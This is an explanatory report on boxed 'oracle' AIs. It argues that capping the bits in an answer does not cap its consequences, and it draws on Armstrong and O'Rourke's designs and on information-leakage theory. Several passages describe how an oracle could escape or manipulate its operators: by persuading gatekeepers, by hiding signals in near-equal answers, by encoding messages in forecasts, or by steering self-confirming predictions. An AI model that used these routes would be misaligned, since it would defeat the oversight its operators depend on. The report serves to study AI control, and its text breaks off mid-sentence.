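# Why Limiting the Information in an AI's Output Does Not Limit Its Consequences

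## Answer-only AI and the idea of counting its bits

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that is allowed to affect the world only by answering questions. Any further effects come from people, or their machines, acting on its answers. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The proposal is meant for powerful systems whose goals nobody has been able to check. An oracle is easier to monitor than a system with many channels to the outside world because its answers are its only one.

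Some proposals also cap the size of the answer. A system that may reply only "yes" or "no" transmits at most one bit per question, which may at first seem too little to cause harm. Whether the cap makes the system as safe as people hope depends on how the amount of information in an answer relates to the size of its consequences.

### Why confine an AI to answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the proposal at length in *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They concluded that an answer-only AI might in general be safer than an unrestricted one, but that it remains potentially dangerous.

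A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives several reasons to confine an AI to answering questions anyway. A well-built box leaves persuasion as the only escape route, whereas an AI with access to a factory would have many others. The paper also argues that libertarians, communists and Kantians would each want to put different values into an AI that acts by itself, but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Finally, confinement leaves room for further precautions. The operators can check a random sample of the answers, for instance, or put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie works only if they all happen to tell the same one.

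The dangers come from the answers. The companion paper's main concern is social engineering, or talking people into things. It cites informal games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. The gatekeepers stood to earn $10 by refusing, but three out of five let him out. Five games are weak evidence of how a real system would fare, but they count against the idea that a channel is harmless because it carries only text. An oracle could also supply brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

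All of this can happen even if the box works. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed for the sake of argument that the box is perfect, so the AI can affect the world only through its answers. They observed that this influence is still a problem.

### The appeal of a short answer

If an AI can cause harm through its answers, an obvious response is to make them shorter. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests limiting the output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", because the AI would then need considerably longer to persuade people. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described an oracle that answers only yes/no questions, each with a single bit. Armstrong and O'Rourke developed their own version, the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list that its operators fix in advance.

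The same idea occurs to people who have read none of this literature. *AI box question*, a forum post, grants that a superintelligence with a text terminal could do anything to the human at the other end, then asks why it could not be restricted to "Yes", "No", "Maybe" and a few other stock replies. The poster cannot see what risk would remain. Some respondents doubted that anyone would keep such a system confined, given how readily developers give web access to the models they already have. Others doubted that so restricted a system could do enough good, or that its builders could debug it without looking at far more than a few short outputs. These are fair points about practice, but they do not explain how a "Maybe" could be dangerous if the confinement holds.

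A bit limit is attractive partly because it is easy to state and enforce. A cap of k bits leaves at most 2^k possible outputs. To enforce it, the operators list the permitted outputs and put a small program in front of the channel that passes anything on the list and discards everything else. They can do this without understanding the AI or defining what counts as the oracle. Controlling the system's motives is much harder. According to the companion paper, even a rule about staying in the box would need a definition of the oracle that covers copies of its code, slightly modified copies, and any collection of programs that together behave in the same way.

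The limit also does not weaken as the system improves. A far more intelligent oracle has better reasons for its choice, but it chooses from the same list. Limits on an oracle's input do weaken. The companion paper rates them as less useful because a capable system could infer a huge amount from any question, and its operators would have no way of knowing how much they had given away. A one-bit limit on output allows only two possible answers, however much the system has inferred.

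### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

The measure comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory. Shannon treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. A communication system has to work for every possible selection, because its designer does not know which one the sender will make. The amount of information therefore depends on the size of the set. Choosing one of M equally likely messages produces log₂ M **bits**. A fair coin toss produces one bit, and an answer from a list of 1,024 produces ten, because 1,024 = 2^10. An answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" produces log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

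When the possibilities are not equally likely, the corresponding average is the **entropy**. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin again gives one bit. A biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict. The list of 1,024 answers has ten bits of entropy if all are equally likely. If one answer comes up 99% of the time and the other 1,023 share the last 1% evenly, the entropy falls to about 0.18 bits.

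Entropy can never exceed the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so a short list of answers guarantees low entropy. But an oracle with an entropy of only 0.18 bits may still have all 1,024 answers available, if it almost always gives the same one and rarely gives any of the other 1,023. A bit limit, in the sense that matters here, caps the number of available outputs, which is stricter than requiring low entropy.

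**Mutual information** is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once someone has seen Y. Suppose that a fair coin lands out of sight and an informant reports the result, correctly nine times out of ten. The listener began with one bit of uncertainty. After the report the listener faces what amounts to a 90/10 coin, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the report was worth about 0.53 bits. Now take the biased coin and an informant who always reports heads. This informant is also right nine times out of ten, but the mutual information is zero, because the report would have been the same whichever way the coin fell. With the list of 1,024 equally likely answers, a reliable hint about which half of the list contains the right one is worth one bit and leaves nine.

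A channel's **capacity** is the largest mutual information between its input and output, over all possible input distributions. An error-free channel that carries one choice out of 1,024 has a capacity of ten bits per use. A channel that carries the result of a coin toss but flips it one time in ten has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, which it reaches when the coin is fair. With the 90/10 coin, it carries only about 0.21 bits. Shannon's first example was the teletype, which has 32 symbols and therefore carries up to five bits per symbol. He noted that capacity is a maximum and that the actual rate depends on the source that feeds the channel.

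For an oracle with a limit of k bits, these definitions fit together in one line. Let X be anything at all that the system knows, and let Y be its answer. Then

I(X;Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂(number of possible outputs) ≤ k.

The first step holds because an answer cannot reveal more information about something else than it contains. The second is the rule given above about short lists, and the third is the limit itself. The line does not depend on how intelligent the system is or what it is trying to achieve. This is the mathematical core of the case for bit limits, and it is correct.

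A count of bits also leaves out what the answers mean. Shannon excluded meaning on purpose, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". It was irrelevant for his purposes, because a telegraph company needs to know only how many different messages its line must be able to distinguish. A line that carries one of two messages needs the same equipment whether they are birthday greetings or declarations of war. But someone deciding whether to let an untrusted AI answer a question has to consider what the possible answers mean.

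### From outputs to outcomes

Describing an answer's effects requires a **response function**, which the definitions above do not supply. It gives the probabilities of later events for each possible output. Suppose the manager of an electricity grid asks an oracle whether an old transformer will last the winter. There is perhaps a 98% chance that the manager leaves it in service after a "yes", and a 90% chance that the manager replaces it after a "no". Each answer also leads to its own probabilities of power cuts and of money spent. These numbers depend on how far the manager trusts the oracle, on the budget and on the state of the transformer, so nobody could work them out by inspecting the channel. If the manager files the answers unread, the response function is flat, meaning that the probabilities are the same after "yes" as after "no", but the channel's capacity is unchanged.

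*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, and that its developers should offer a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The first is a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. It must predict what would happen as a result of a given output, so in the terms used here it is an estimate of the response function. The second is a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The third is a *verifier*, which checks the system or its individual outputs and produces a proof that the specification holds relative to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails. The framework does not specify how developers build or contain the AI.

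Most of the difficulty lies in the first two components. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts in complicated ways, so even if "harm" were precisely defined, a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. By comparison, a bit limit looks easy to guarantee. The specification is that the output must be one of the 2^k permitted strings, and the verifier compares the output with the list. The proof is short enough for a person to read, and it doesn't depend on a world model that could be wrong.

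The bit limit seems to do even better than that. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Their highest rank goes to a specification that holds in every possible world and needs no world model. A bit limit fits this description, because a filter that passes only two strings does so in every possible world.

But the bit limit holds in every possible world because it doesn't refer to anything in the world. The same paper notes that without a world model, we can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, although we often want to verify how *outcomes* relate to inputs. For example, we can't conclude that no power cut will follow just because the output contains at most one bit. We also need a response function, which maps outputs to what happens afterwards.

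*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early argument for short answers, recommends the three-answer oracle but adds that the restriction does not stop the system from manipulating people through the content of its answers and so pushing human development in particular directions. The paper does not say how large such a push could be, or whether a tighter limit would make it smaller. If it would, a bit limit would be a crude but workable control on consequences, and operators would only need to make it tight enough. This report examines the claim that limiting how much information an output carries does not, by itself, limit its consequences.

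## The low-bandwidth oracle

The case for the low-bandwidth oracle rests on the claim that a short list of answers is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke give two arguments for this claim, and only one relies on the number of bits.

### The escape model

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, because nobody knows how capable future systems will be or how easily they could manipulate people through their answers. They reason that whatever is safe with such an oracle is also safe with a weaker one.

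In the model, a human asks a question and the oracle chooses, from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}, the output that earns it the most reward. Outputs o₁ to oₙ end the episode in the ordinary way. Output e eventually leads to the oracle's release, which earns strictly more reward than any other outcome. Output e could take any form, such as a bribe, a threat, or a helpful answer whose side effects happen to free the system. The pessimistic assumption is that at least one such output exists, in which case the oracle will choose it.

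The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle leave e off L, their list of permitted answers. The oracle would still prefer e, but it can't send it. In the most extreme version, the operators ask a single question and accept only "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released, and conclude that the oracle is safe.

The list also does part of the work of asking the question, and the reward does the rest. Suppose that L names the companies on a stock exchange, and the operators want to know which company's stock will do best over the next week. The paper suggests the reward

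R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week, counting the best as 1. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The operators read the answer, act on it if they like, wait for the week to end and then pay the reward.

Some questions are harder to score. If the operators ask which research project will succeed and then fund the project that the oracle names, they have nothing to compare it with. The paper proposes funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does, even if the judgement of "better" is subjective. In *Contest*, a forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong (2019) applied this method to a choice among a million AI safety projects. Such an answer carries about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary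 computer text, but it determines which project the operators fund.

### One episode at a time

The design works only if the reward is episodic, meaning that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its current answer, regardless of what happens after the episode ends. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless alone.

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced this work, asked whether that amounts to assuming that the AI will play nice. Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its reward function, so they can in theory make it episodic and also train the oracle in episodes. This reply is fair if the oracle's goal is whatever its designers wrote down, but less reassuring for a trained system, which may have learned some other goal. The list restricts a single answer regardless of what the oracle wants, but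 once there is a second question, the design also depends on the oracle's motives, which nobody has checked.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider an oracle that is slightly non-episodic, meaning it gives future episodes a very small weight. They propose making the oracle lose a lot of reward if it deviates at all from the honest answer. To do this, the operators can shorten the list, ask questions whose answers don't depend on what the operators do, and avoid questions with several close candidates for the top answer.

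The stock question shows why a shorter list helps. If the oracle names the second-best company instead of the best, it loses 1/(|L| − 1) of the maximum reward. With five companies, that is a quarter. With 1,025 companies, it is less than a thousandth, so the oracle could use its choice among the top few companies to send a hidden signal and lose almost no reward. This is a good reason to keep lists short, but the size of the lost reward doesn't indicate how much happens when the operators act on an answer.

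### Inspection and length

One argument in the paper for believing that the answers on L are safe is that the operators have checked them. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe L as a set of outputs that are "known or strongly suspected to be safe". To build such a list, the operators have to work out what people would do on receiving each answer, and remove it if the oracle might get free as a result. They are inspecting the consequences of each answer, and the length of the list matters only because each inspection takes work. They might check ten answers in an afternoon, but nobody is going to trace the consequences of funding each of a million projects.

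The paper's other argument does not rely on inspecting individual messages. If the operators want the oracle to be able to express general answers, they might estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do the damage, and permit every message shorter than K. This assumes that only sufficiently long messages can be dangerous.

The assumption is somewhat plausible for persuasion, since talking a reluctant gatekeeper into opening the box probably takes more than one word. But K depends on the question and the people who read the answer, as well as on the message. If the operators ask "Should we connect you to the internet?" and intend to follow the advice, then "yes" releases the oracle, and K is a single bit. The same "yes" is harmless in reply to a question about a chess opening. To establish K, the operators would need to know how people would react to every message below it,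 which is the inspection they were hoping to avoid.

A better argument for limiting length is based on probability, but it assumes that operators fill their list of possible outputs blindly. If one possible output in 10,000 is dangerous, a blindly filled list of two has a 0.02% chance of containing a dangerous entry, while a list of 1,024 has a chance of nearly 10%. In practice, operators choose answers that they would act on, because an oracle is no use to them otherwise, and those answers are the most likely to have large effects.

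A toy simulation shows how easily we can mistake one argument for the other. An oracle has to predict a number between −5 and 5, and its prediction influences what the number turns out to be. A prediction of 2.5 hacks the set-up and earns a perfect score. An oracle restricted to the 11 whole numbers could not predict 2.5, and over 1,000 runs it settled on −2 about half the time and on −3 the rest. An oracle that could choose in steps of a tenth, which gave it 101 possible predictions, found the hack and predicted 2.5 every time after that.

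The oracle's safety depended on whether the dangerous answer was on its list. The short list, at about 3.5 bits, was safe because it had only whole numbers and the cheat was at 2.5. The longer list, at 6.7 bits, included the cheat. If the cheat had been at 2, the short list of 11 answers would have included it too. The operators could also have made the longer list safe by removing the cheating entries, which would have barely reduced its bandwidth.

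### Between 1 and 140,000 bits

In 2022 a contributor to an online forum tried to find how many bits we could safely accept from a boxed AI. If the AI can say only "yes" or "no", and we would refuse to let it out after either answer, the threshold is at least one bit. For an upper bound, the contributor used a gatekeeper game like Yudkowsky's, which the player in the AI's role won in a conversation of about 14,000 words. At roughly 10 bits of entropy per English word, the conversation contained 140,000 bits, so the threshold must be lower than this.

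A range that spans five orders of magnitude would not help an engineer much, and narrowing it would not help either, because neither end measures consequences. The test at the lower end is whether you would open the box. It doesn't cover what you would do if the AI answered "yes" to your question, which matters more if you had asked whether to launch a missile.

The upper end is the length of one conversation that happened to work, and the gatekeeper might have given in after half as many words. Ten bits per word measures how predictable English is, not how persuasive these words were. One respondent compared the conversation with 140,000 separate forecasts of "rain" or "no rain", which contain the same number of bits, and thought the forecasts would have no chance of persuading anyone of anything. Another replied that an AI could encode a message in the forecasts. That may be right, but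 then the danger depends on whether anybody decodes the message, and we can't determine that by counting the forecasts.

### Safe from what?

So far, "safe" has meant that an answer does not lead to the AI's release. Armstrong and O'Rourke build this definition into their model, where e is the only dangerous output. The definition leaves out every harm that an oracle can cause from inside its box. It is still reasonable for a paper about escape, since an arbitrarily intelligent system at large could do more damage than almost any single answer.

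Suppose a government can afford to repair only one of two dams and asks which is in worse condition. If the oracle names the wrong one, the other may burst and flood the valley. Neither answer frees the oracle, so both belong on L by the paper's standard. The reward does not discourage harmful answers either. In the stock question, it depends only on the companies' ranks, so an answer that sent every other company into bankruptcy would receive the same reward as one that merely identified a good investment.

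A commenter on *Contest* gave a more worrying example. Suppose the operators ask a low-bandwidth oracle to choose from a list of actions, one of which would stop another AI, a hostile one, from arising. If the hostile AI did arise, it could set the oracle's reward to the maximum, so an oracle that foresaw this would recommend a different action. It would do this without leaving its box or giving an answer that wasn't on the list. It wouldn't need to persuade the operators, because they had asked for its advice and were ready to take it.

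### Answers that make themselves true

The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle always read its answer, so the answer can change the events it is about. If the oracle predicts that a stock will rise, investors may buy the stock and drive up its price. Such a prediction is **self-confirming**, meaning that it comes true because people know about it. *Contest* accepts that low-bandwidth answers can be self-confirming, but argues that having only a few possible answers limits the scope for manipulation.

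Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the **counterfactual oracle**, avoids the problem by paying the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Every so often, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the prediction. This is called an erasure. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone sees what it wrote. Its reward is

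R = I_E · S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the prediction, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the best average score to an honest estimate. The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, and it has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers. This design needs no bit limit, and the operators can ask for as much data as they like. It takes away the oracle's motive and leaves the channel wide open, whereas the low-bandwidth oracle keeps the motive and has a narrow channel.

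The paper tests the counterfactual design on 26 fictional companies, and the numbers are useful for understanding self-confirming answers in general. If nobody sees the prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If the prediction is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes

0.7 × (undisturbed profit) + 0.6 × (prediction).

Company 20's undisturbed profit is 6, so the counterfactual oracle, which has no motive to influence people, learns to predict 6. When people read this prediction, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The prediction is therefore wrong, and publishing it still raised the profit by 1.8.

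Now suppose the oracle is rewarded for correctly predicting what happens after publication. Its prediction p must then satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, and the only solution is 10.5. If the oracle publishes 10.5, the company makes 10.5, which is 75% more than it would have made without a prediction. This happens even if the oracle has no goal involving the company. If people reacted more strongly, with a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the only accurate prediction would be 42, seven times the undisturbed profit.

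A shorter list does not prevent this. Suppose the operators permit only two profit predictions for the same company, 0 and 20. If the oracle predicts 0, the company makes 4.2, so the error is 4.2. If it predicts 20, the company makes 16.2, so the error is 3.8. An oracle that minimizes its error will therefore say 20, even though the undisturbed profit of 6 is much closer to 0. That one-bit answer leads to nearly four times the profit that the other answer would have.

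Armstrong and O'Rourke have a condition that rules such questions out. They add a blank answer ∅ to the list, which stands for the oracle producing no output, and call a reward **top answer preserving** if

arg max E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = arg max E[R(o′)],

where both sides range over the answers o′ on the list. The left side picks out the answer that would score best if the oracle had stayed silent. The right side picks out the answer that scores best when the oracle can give it and people can react. When the two agree, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would. With the predictions 0 and 20 they disagree, so the operators should not ask that question. According to the paper, the worst questions are those where the oracle can turn an unlikely possibility into a likely one just by naming it.

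In another experiment in the paper, an oracle had to pick the most profitable of 14 numbered companies. If the companies did not react to the answer, the right choice was always the lowest number. If they did react, it was the lowest even number, unless that was 20 above the lowest odd number. Given only companies 3 and 20, an oracle should name 3 in the first case and 20 in the second. A choice among 14 companies carries at most 3.8 bits in either case, so the difference comes entirely from how the companies respond.

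The condition is useful, but it ensures only that giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best, and the effect can still be large. Suppose one company's stock would have beaten its rivals by 1% without the oracle's answer. The oracle names it, investors sell everything else to buy it, and it beats its rivals by 50%. The same stock is best either way, so the condition holds, but a great deal of money has changed hands because of the answer.

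A thought experiment from 2019 suggests that there is no limit in principle to how bad a self-confirming answer can get. A donor who could give you anything up to £2,000,000 has written you a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the amount you will receive, and then writes a new cheque for £1 less than you predicted. The only accurate prediction is zero, and you get nothing. If the donor instead adds £1, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither result depends on the amount of the original cheque, and both would be the same if the adjustment were a penny instead of a pound.

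Shortening the list of permitted predictions doesn't help here either. If the list contains only zero and £2,000,000, an oracle facing the first donor will still predict zero, because predicting £2,000,000 would be wrong by £1. You lose a donation of £1,999,999 to make the prediction £1 more accurate.

Real donors don't behave like this. They tend to have already decided how much to give, and self-fulfilling predictions, which sometimes occur in politics, mostly change outcomes that were already close. A more plausible example is a prediction that makes somebody change their plans. Suppose the owner of a company that earns £100,000 a year asks for a forecast of next year's profit, and the oracle predicts zero. The owner concludes that a disaster is coming and closes the business, so the profit is zero.

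A more exotic oracle might forecast a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, and read as letters of the alphabet, this spells SUPERINT. An owner who followed this suggestion and built a superintelligence might well earn exactly that much. Specifying a sum of this size to the penny takes about 44 bits, so a short list of allowed forecasts would almost certainly exclude it. The low-bandwidth oracle therefore has an advantage against the strangest manipulations, which need more bits, but any sensible list of profit forecasts will still include zero.

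### Shortening the AI instead of the answer

Limits on information can also apply to the AI itself. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed restricting what a system knows and plans by making the system as small as possible. MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the length of the shortest specification that will do the job.

The proposal assumes that developers already have an opaque AI that can improve other AIs. They ask it to rewrite an AI to be as compact as possible while still able to learn any subject it is taught. Vocabulary, history and most of science take up a lot of space and can be learned later, so the rewriting should remove them. It should also remove hidden plans, because a plan to do something specific in the outside world has to contain facts about that world, which a bare learner doesn't need. The developers then teach each copy of the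 small learner one narrow subject, record everything they put in, and restart each copy from a saved state so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge across tasks.

One objection is that a cunning system might hide its plans inside structures that the learner needs. Drexler replies that the rewriting process can build new, simpler structures that serve the same purpose, so nobody has to understand the old ones to discard them. This seems right as long as the unwanted content makes the program longer. *Intelligence modules*, a forum post about the same idea, suggests that a component that parses language could turn out to be a general intelligence motivated to understand language. In that case, it is hard to say in advance whether a purpose-built parser would be shorter.

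Counting bits makes more sense for hidden plans than for answers, because a detailed plan needs a certain amount of information and a smaller system has less room for one. But the count applies only to what the system contains when it starts work, and does not limit the consequences of its output. In one of Drexler's examples, specialists together design machinery at a superhuman level, and what the machinery does depends on the design and on who builds it. Drexler accepts that his techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because people could combine narrow, harmless specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities.

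## What information leakage measures count

Computer scientists were measuring how much information escapes from untrusted programs long before anyone proposed doing the same with an oracle. Their usual concern was secrecy. When a program handles confidential data, its designers want to know how much an outsider can learn from its output. Several measures exist, all in bits, but they can differ sharply on which of two leaks is worse.

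### No leakage at all

The strictest requirement is that nothing leaks. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called this **noninterference**. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, the idea became one of the most influential in computer security theory and underpins the military's rules for computers that hold both secret and public data.

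The formal definition works by deletion. Let w be any sequence of commands that users might give to a computer, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence after we delete every command from group G. Then G does not interfere with another group if, for every sequence w and every user u in that other group,

out_u(w) = out_u(P_G(w)),

where out_u is whatever the computer shows to u at the end. The paper's example concerns commands that create, write, modify or delete a certain file. If these commands do not interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, the computer will always tell that user that there is no such file, whatever anyone has done with it since.

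This definition covers effects as well as knowledge, because it compares what happens when G acts with what happens when G does nothing. If a perfectly boxed oracle did not interfere with its readers, they would see the same thing whether or not it answered, so it could not affect the world through them. A limit of zero bits therefore does limit consequences, but an oracle that met it would be useless.

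Later work on leakage mostly requires that the output not depend on the secret, which is a weaker condition for our purposes. A program that prints "evacuate the city" for every secret input meets this condition because its output reveals nothing about the secret, but people may still evacuate after reading it.

Even the weaker condition is too strict for most useful programs. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) gives the example of a password checker. It has to reject wrong passwords, and every rejection reveals something about the right one. An election has to reveal the tally even though the individual votes are secret. If some leakage is unavoidable, designers need a way to tell a small leak from a large one.

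### Averages and guesses

Smith considered a program that takes a secret X and produces a public output Y. An adversary knows beforehand how likely each value of X is, and then sees Y. Most researchers at the time defined the program's leakage as the mutual information between X and Y, I(X;Y), also called **Shannon leakage**. Suppose the secret is a 32-bit number and all values are equally likely. A program that always outputs 0 leaks nothing, and one that outputs the secret leaks all 32 bits. A program that outputs only the last five bits of the secret leaks five bits, and the other 27 remain unknown.

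For a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same secret, Shannon leakage is zero exactly when the output does not depend on the secret. Smith regarded this as only a sanity check. It shows that zero leakage is meaningful, but not that a leak of nine bits is worse than a leak of eight.

To show that it may not be, he compared two programs that handle a secret of 8k bits, where k is at least 2 and every value is equally likely. The all-or-nothing program checks whether the last three bits of the secret are all zero. If they are, which happens one time in eight, it outputs the whole secret. Otherwise it outputs 1, and the adversary learns only that the last three bits are not all zero, which is worth log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Its Shannon leakage is therefore

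(1/8) × 8k + (7/8) × 0.19 ≈ k + 0.17 bits.

The partial program always outputs the last k + 1 bits, so its Shannon leakage is k + 1 bits. By this measure, it is slightly worse than the all-or-nothing program.

The all-or-nothing program is more useful to an adversary who wants the whole secret, because it reveals the secret one time in eight. The partial program always leaves 7k − 1 bits unknown, so the chance of guessing the secret in one try is 2^−(7k−1). With a 64-bit secret (k = 8), the all-or-nothing program leaks fewer bits, 8.17 compared with 9, but gives the adversary a one in eight chance of a correct guess, compared with about one in 36 quadrillion for the partial program.

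Shannon leakage is an average, so it barely distinguishes a one-in-eight chance of revealing the whole secret from the certainty of revealing an eighth of it.

Smith found that the theorems connecting entropy to guessing do not help much here. One gives a minimum for the average number of guesses an adversary will need. For the program that copies five bits out of 32, it guarantees an average of at least 33 million, and the true figure is 67 million. But the average can be huge even when the adversary has a good chance of guessing right the first time, as the all-or-nothing program shows. Another theorem, Fano's inequality, gives a minimum for the chance that the first guess is wrong. For the same five-bit program, it guarantees a chance of only 81%, while the true figure is above 99.9999%. Nobody can tighten this minimum much in general, because it is already close to the true figure of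 seven in eight for the all-or-nothing program with a large k.

Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. He defined the **vulnerability** of a secret as the probability of its likeliest value,

V(X) = max p(x),

and its vulnerability after the output as the average of the same quantity over the possible outputs,

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y).

The **min-entropy leakage** is log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X)), so one bit of leakage doubles the chance of guessing the secret in one try. When the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. The table gives the results for a 64-bit secret, including those for a third program that Smith used for comparison.

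| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals everything one time in eight | 8.17 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |
| Always reveals the last 9 bits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Always reveals all but the last 3 bits | 61 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |

Min-entropy leakage ranks the all-or-nothing program and the nine-bit program sensibly. But it gives the all-or-nothing program the same score as a program that reveals all but three bits of the secret, although the two are dangerous in different circumstances. An adversary who can make eight guesses will always find the secret when only three bits are missing, but will usually fail against the all-or-nothing program. If a single wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because the adversary knows when it has revealed the secret and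 can wait for that moment. Smith accepted that one number cannot easily describe such different threats.

A limit of fewer than 62 bits on the output would rule out the all-or-nothing program. The output's entropy is only 8.17 bits, but it has just over 2^61 possible values, so encoding them all would take at least 62 bits.

Min-entropy leakage measures only the factor by which an adversary's chance of guessing correctly has grown. Suppose a password checker tells an adversary whether one particular guess is right. If the password is a random 64-bit number, the leakage is one bit, and the adversary's chance rises from one in 18 quintillion to one in nine quintillion. The leakage is also one bit if the adversary had already narrowed the password down to two candidates, but the adversary then knows the password.

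### Bits of unequal worth

All this assumes that the adversary wants the whole secret and that every secret is worth the same. *When Not All Bits Are Equal* (2014) describes the popular measures, including both of those above, as best suited to secrets that are monolithic and equally valuable. A bank's computer might hold a customer's account number and favourite colour, and a bit of the account number would be worth more to a thief than a bit of the colour.

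*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) measures leakage with a **gain function** g(w, x), which specifies how much an adversary gains from guess w when the secret is x. The function can assign a gain to a guess that is close to the secret or partly right. It can also describe an adversary who has several tries or wants to know only some property of the secret.

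Before seeing the output, the adversary makes the guess with the highest expected gain, which is worth

V_g(X) = max_w Σ p(x) g(w, x).

After seeing it, the adversary can choose a different guess for each output y, and the average gain becomes

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y p(y) max_w Σ_x p(x|y) g(w, x).

The **g-leakage** is log₂ of V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X). If the gain is 1 for guessing the whole secret and 0 for anything else, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

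Suppose an exam has two true/false questions, one worth 99 marks and the other worth one, and a student who knows nothing about the subject overhears one of the answers. The Shannon leakage is one bit, whichever answer it is. The min-entropy leakage is also one bit, because the chance of getting both questions right has risen from a quarter to a half. But the student's expected mark rises from 50 to 99.5 if the answer is to the 99-mark question, and from 50 to 50.5 if it is to the one-mark question. With marks as the gain, the g-leakage is 0.99 bits in the first case and 0.014 bits in the second.

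This is an improvement, and researchers still build on it. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) uses gain functions to unify several newer leakage measures. McIver and Morgan (2024) built a formal system for proving how much a program leaks. The person doing the proof writes the adversary's aims into the program as expressions for gain.

Gain functions come closer to measuring consequences than the other measures do, because somebody has to specify what each guess is worth. But g-leakage is the logarithm of a ratio, so the size of the stakes cancels out. If each mark in the exam were worth $1,000 instead of $1, overhearing the big answer would be worth $49,500 instead of $49.50, but the g-leakage would still be 0.99 bits. A limit in bits bounds this ratio under every gain function, but somebody still has to specify how much money is at stake.

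The formula also assumes that the observer knows how the output was produced and makes the best use of it. On this assumption, information never lowers the observer's expected score, because the observer can always ignore it. Suppose a classmate who knows the answer to the 99-mark question always whispers the opposite. A student who knows about this habit can reverse the answer and score 99.5 on average, so the g-leakage is the same as if the classmate were honest. A student who trusts the classmate will score 0.5 on average. Leakage measures of this kind describe only the student who knows about the habit, but the operators of an untrusted oracle may be in the position of the student who trusts the classmate.

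### Short messages

Designers also have to consider how quickly information gets out. A **covert channel** is a way of communicating through a computer system that its designers did not intend. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) studies systems that hold data at two levels of secrecy, Low and High. Low programs may send information to High programs, but High programs must not send secrets to Low ones.

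They argued that practical systems can never get rid of covert channels entirely. In one of their examples, a Low program sends a High payroll program a request to calculate somebody's pay, then waits for confirmation before resetting the week's hours to zero. The payroll program can send secrets to the Low program by varying how long it takes to confirm. Blocking the confirmation closes this channel, but then the Low program can't detect whether its request arrived, and the system may delete the hours before the payroll program has read them.

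Designers have to decide how much leakage to tolerate, and they have usually set the limit by capacity, in bits per second. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, known as the Orange Book, classed a covert channel as fast if it could carry more than 100 bits per second. It treated less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to audit any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds. Even at one bit every ten seconds, a program could leak a 56-bit encryption key, the standard length at the time, in under ten minutes.

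Moskowitz and Kang showed that a rate can mislead even when it is zero. Imagine a channel that carries one bit at a time without errors, but takes twice as long over each bit as over the one before. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two and the third takes four. Sending n bits takes

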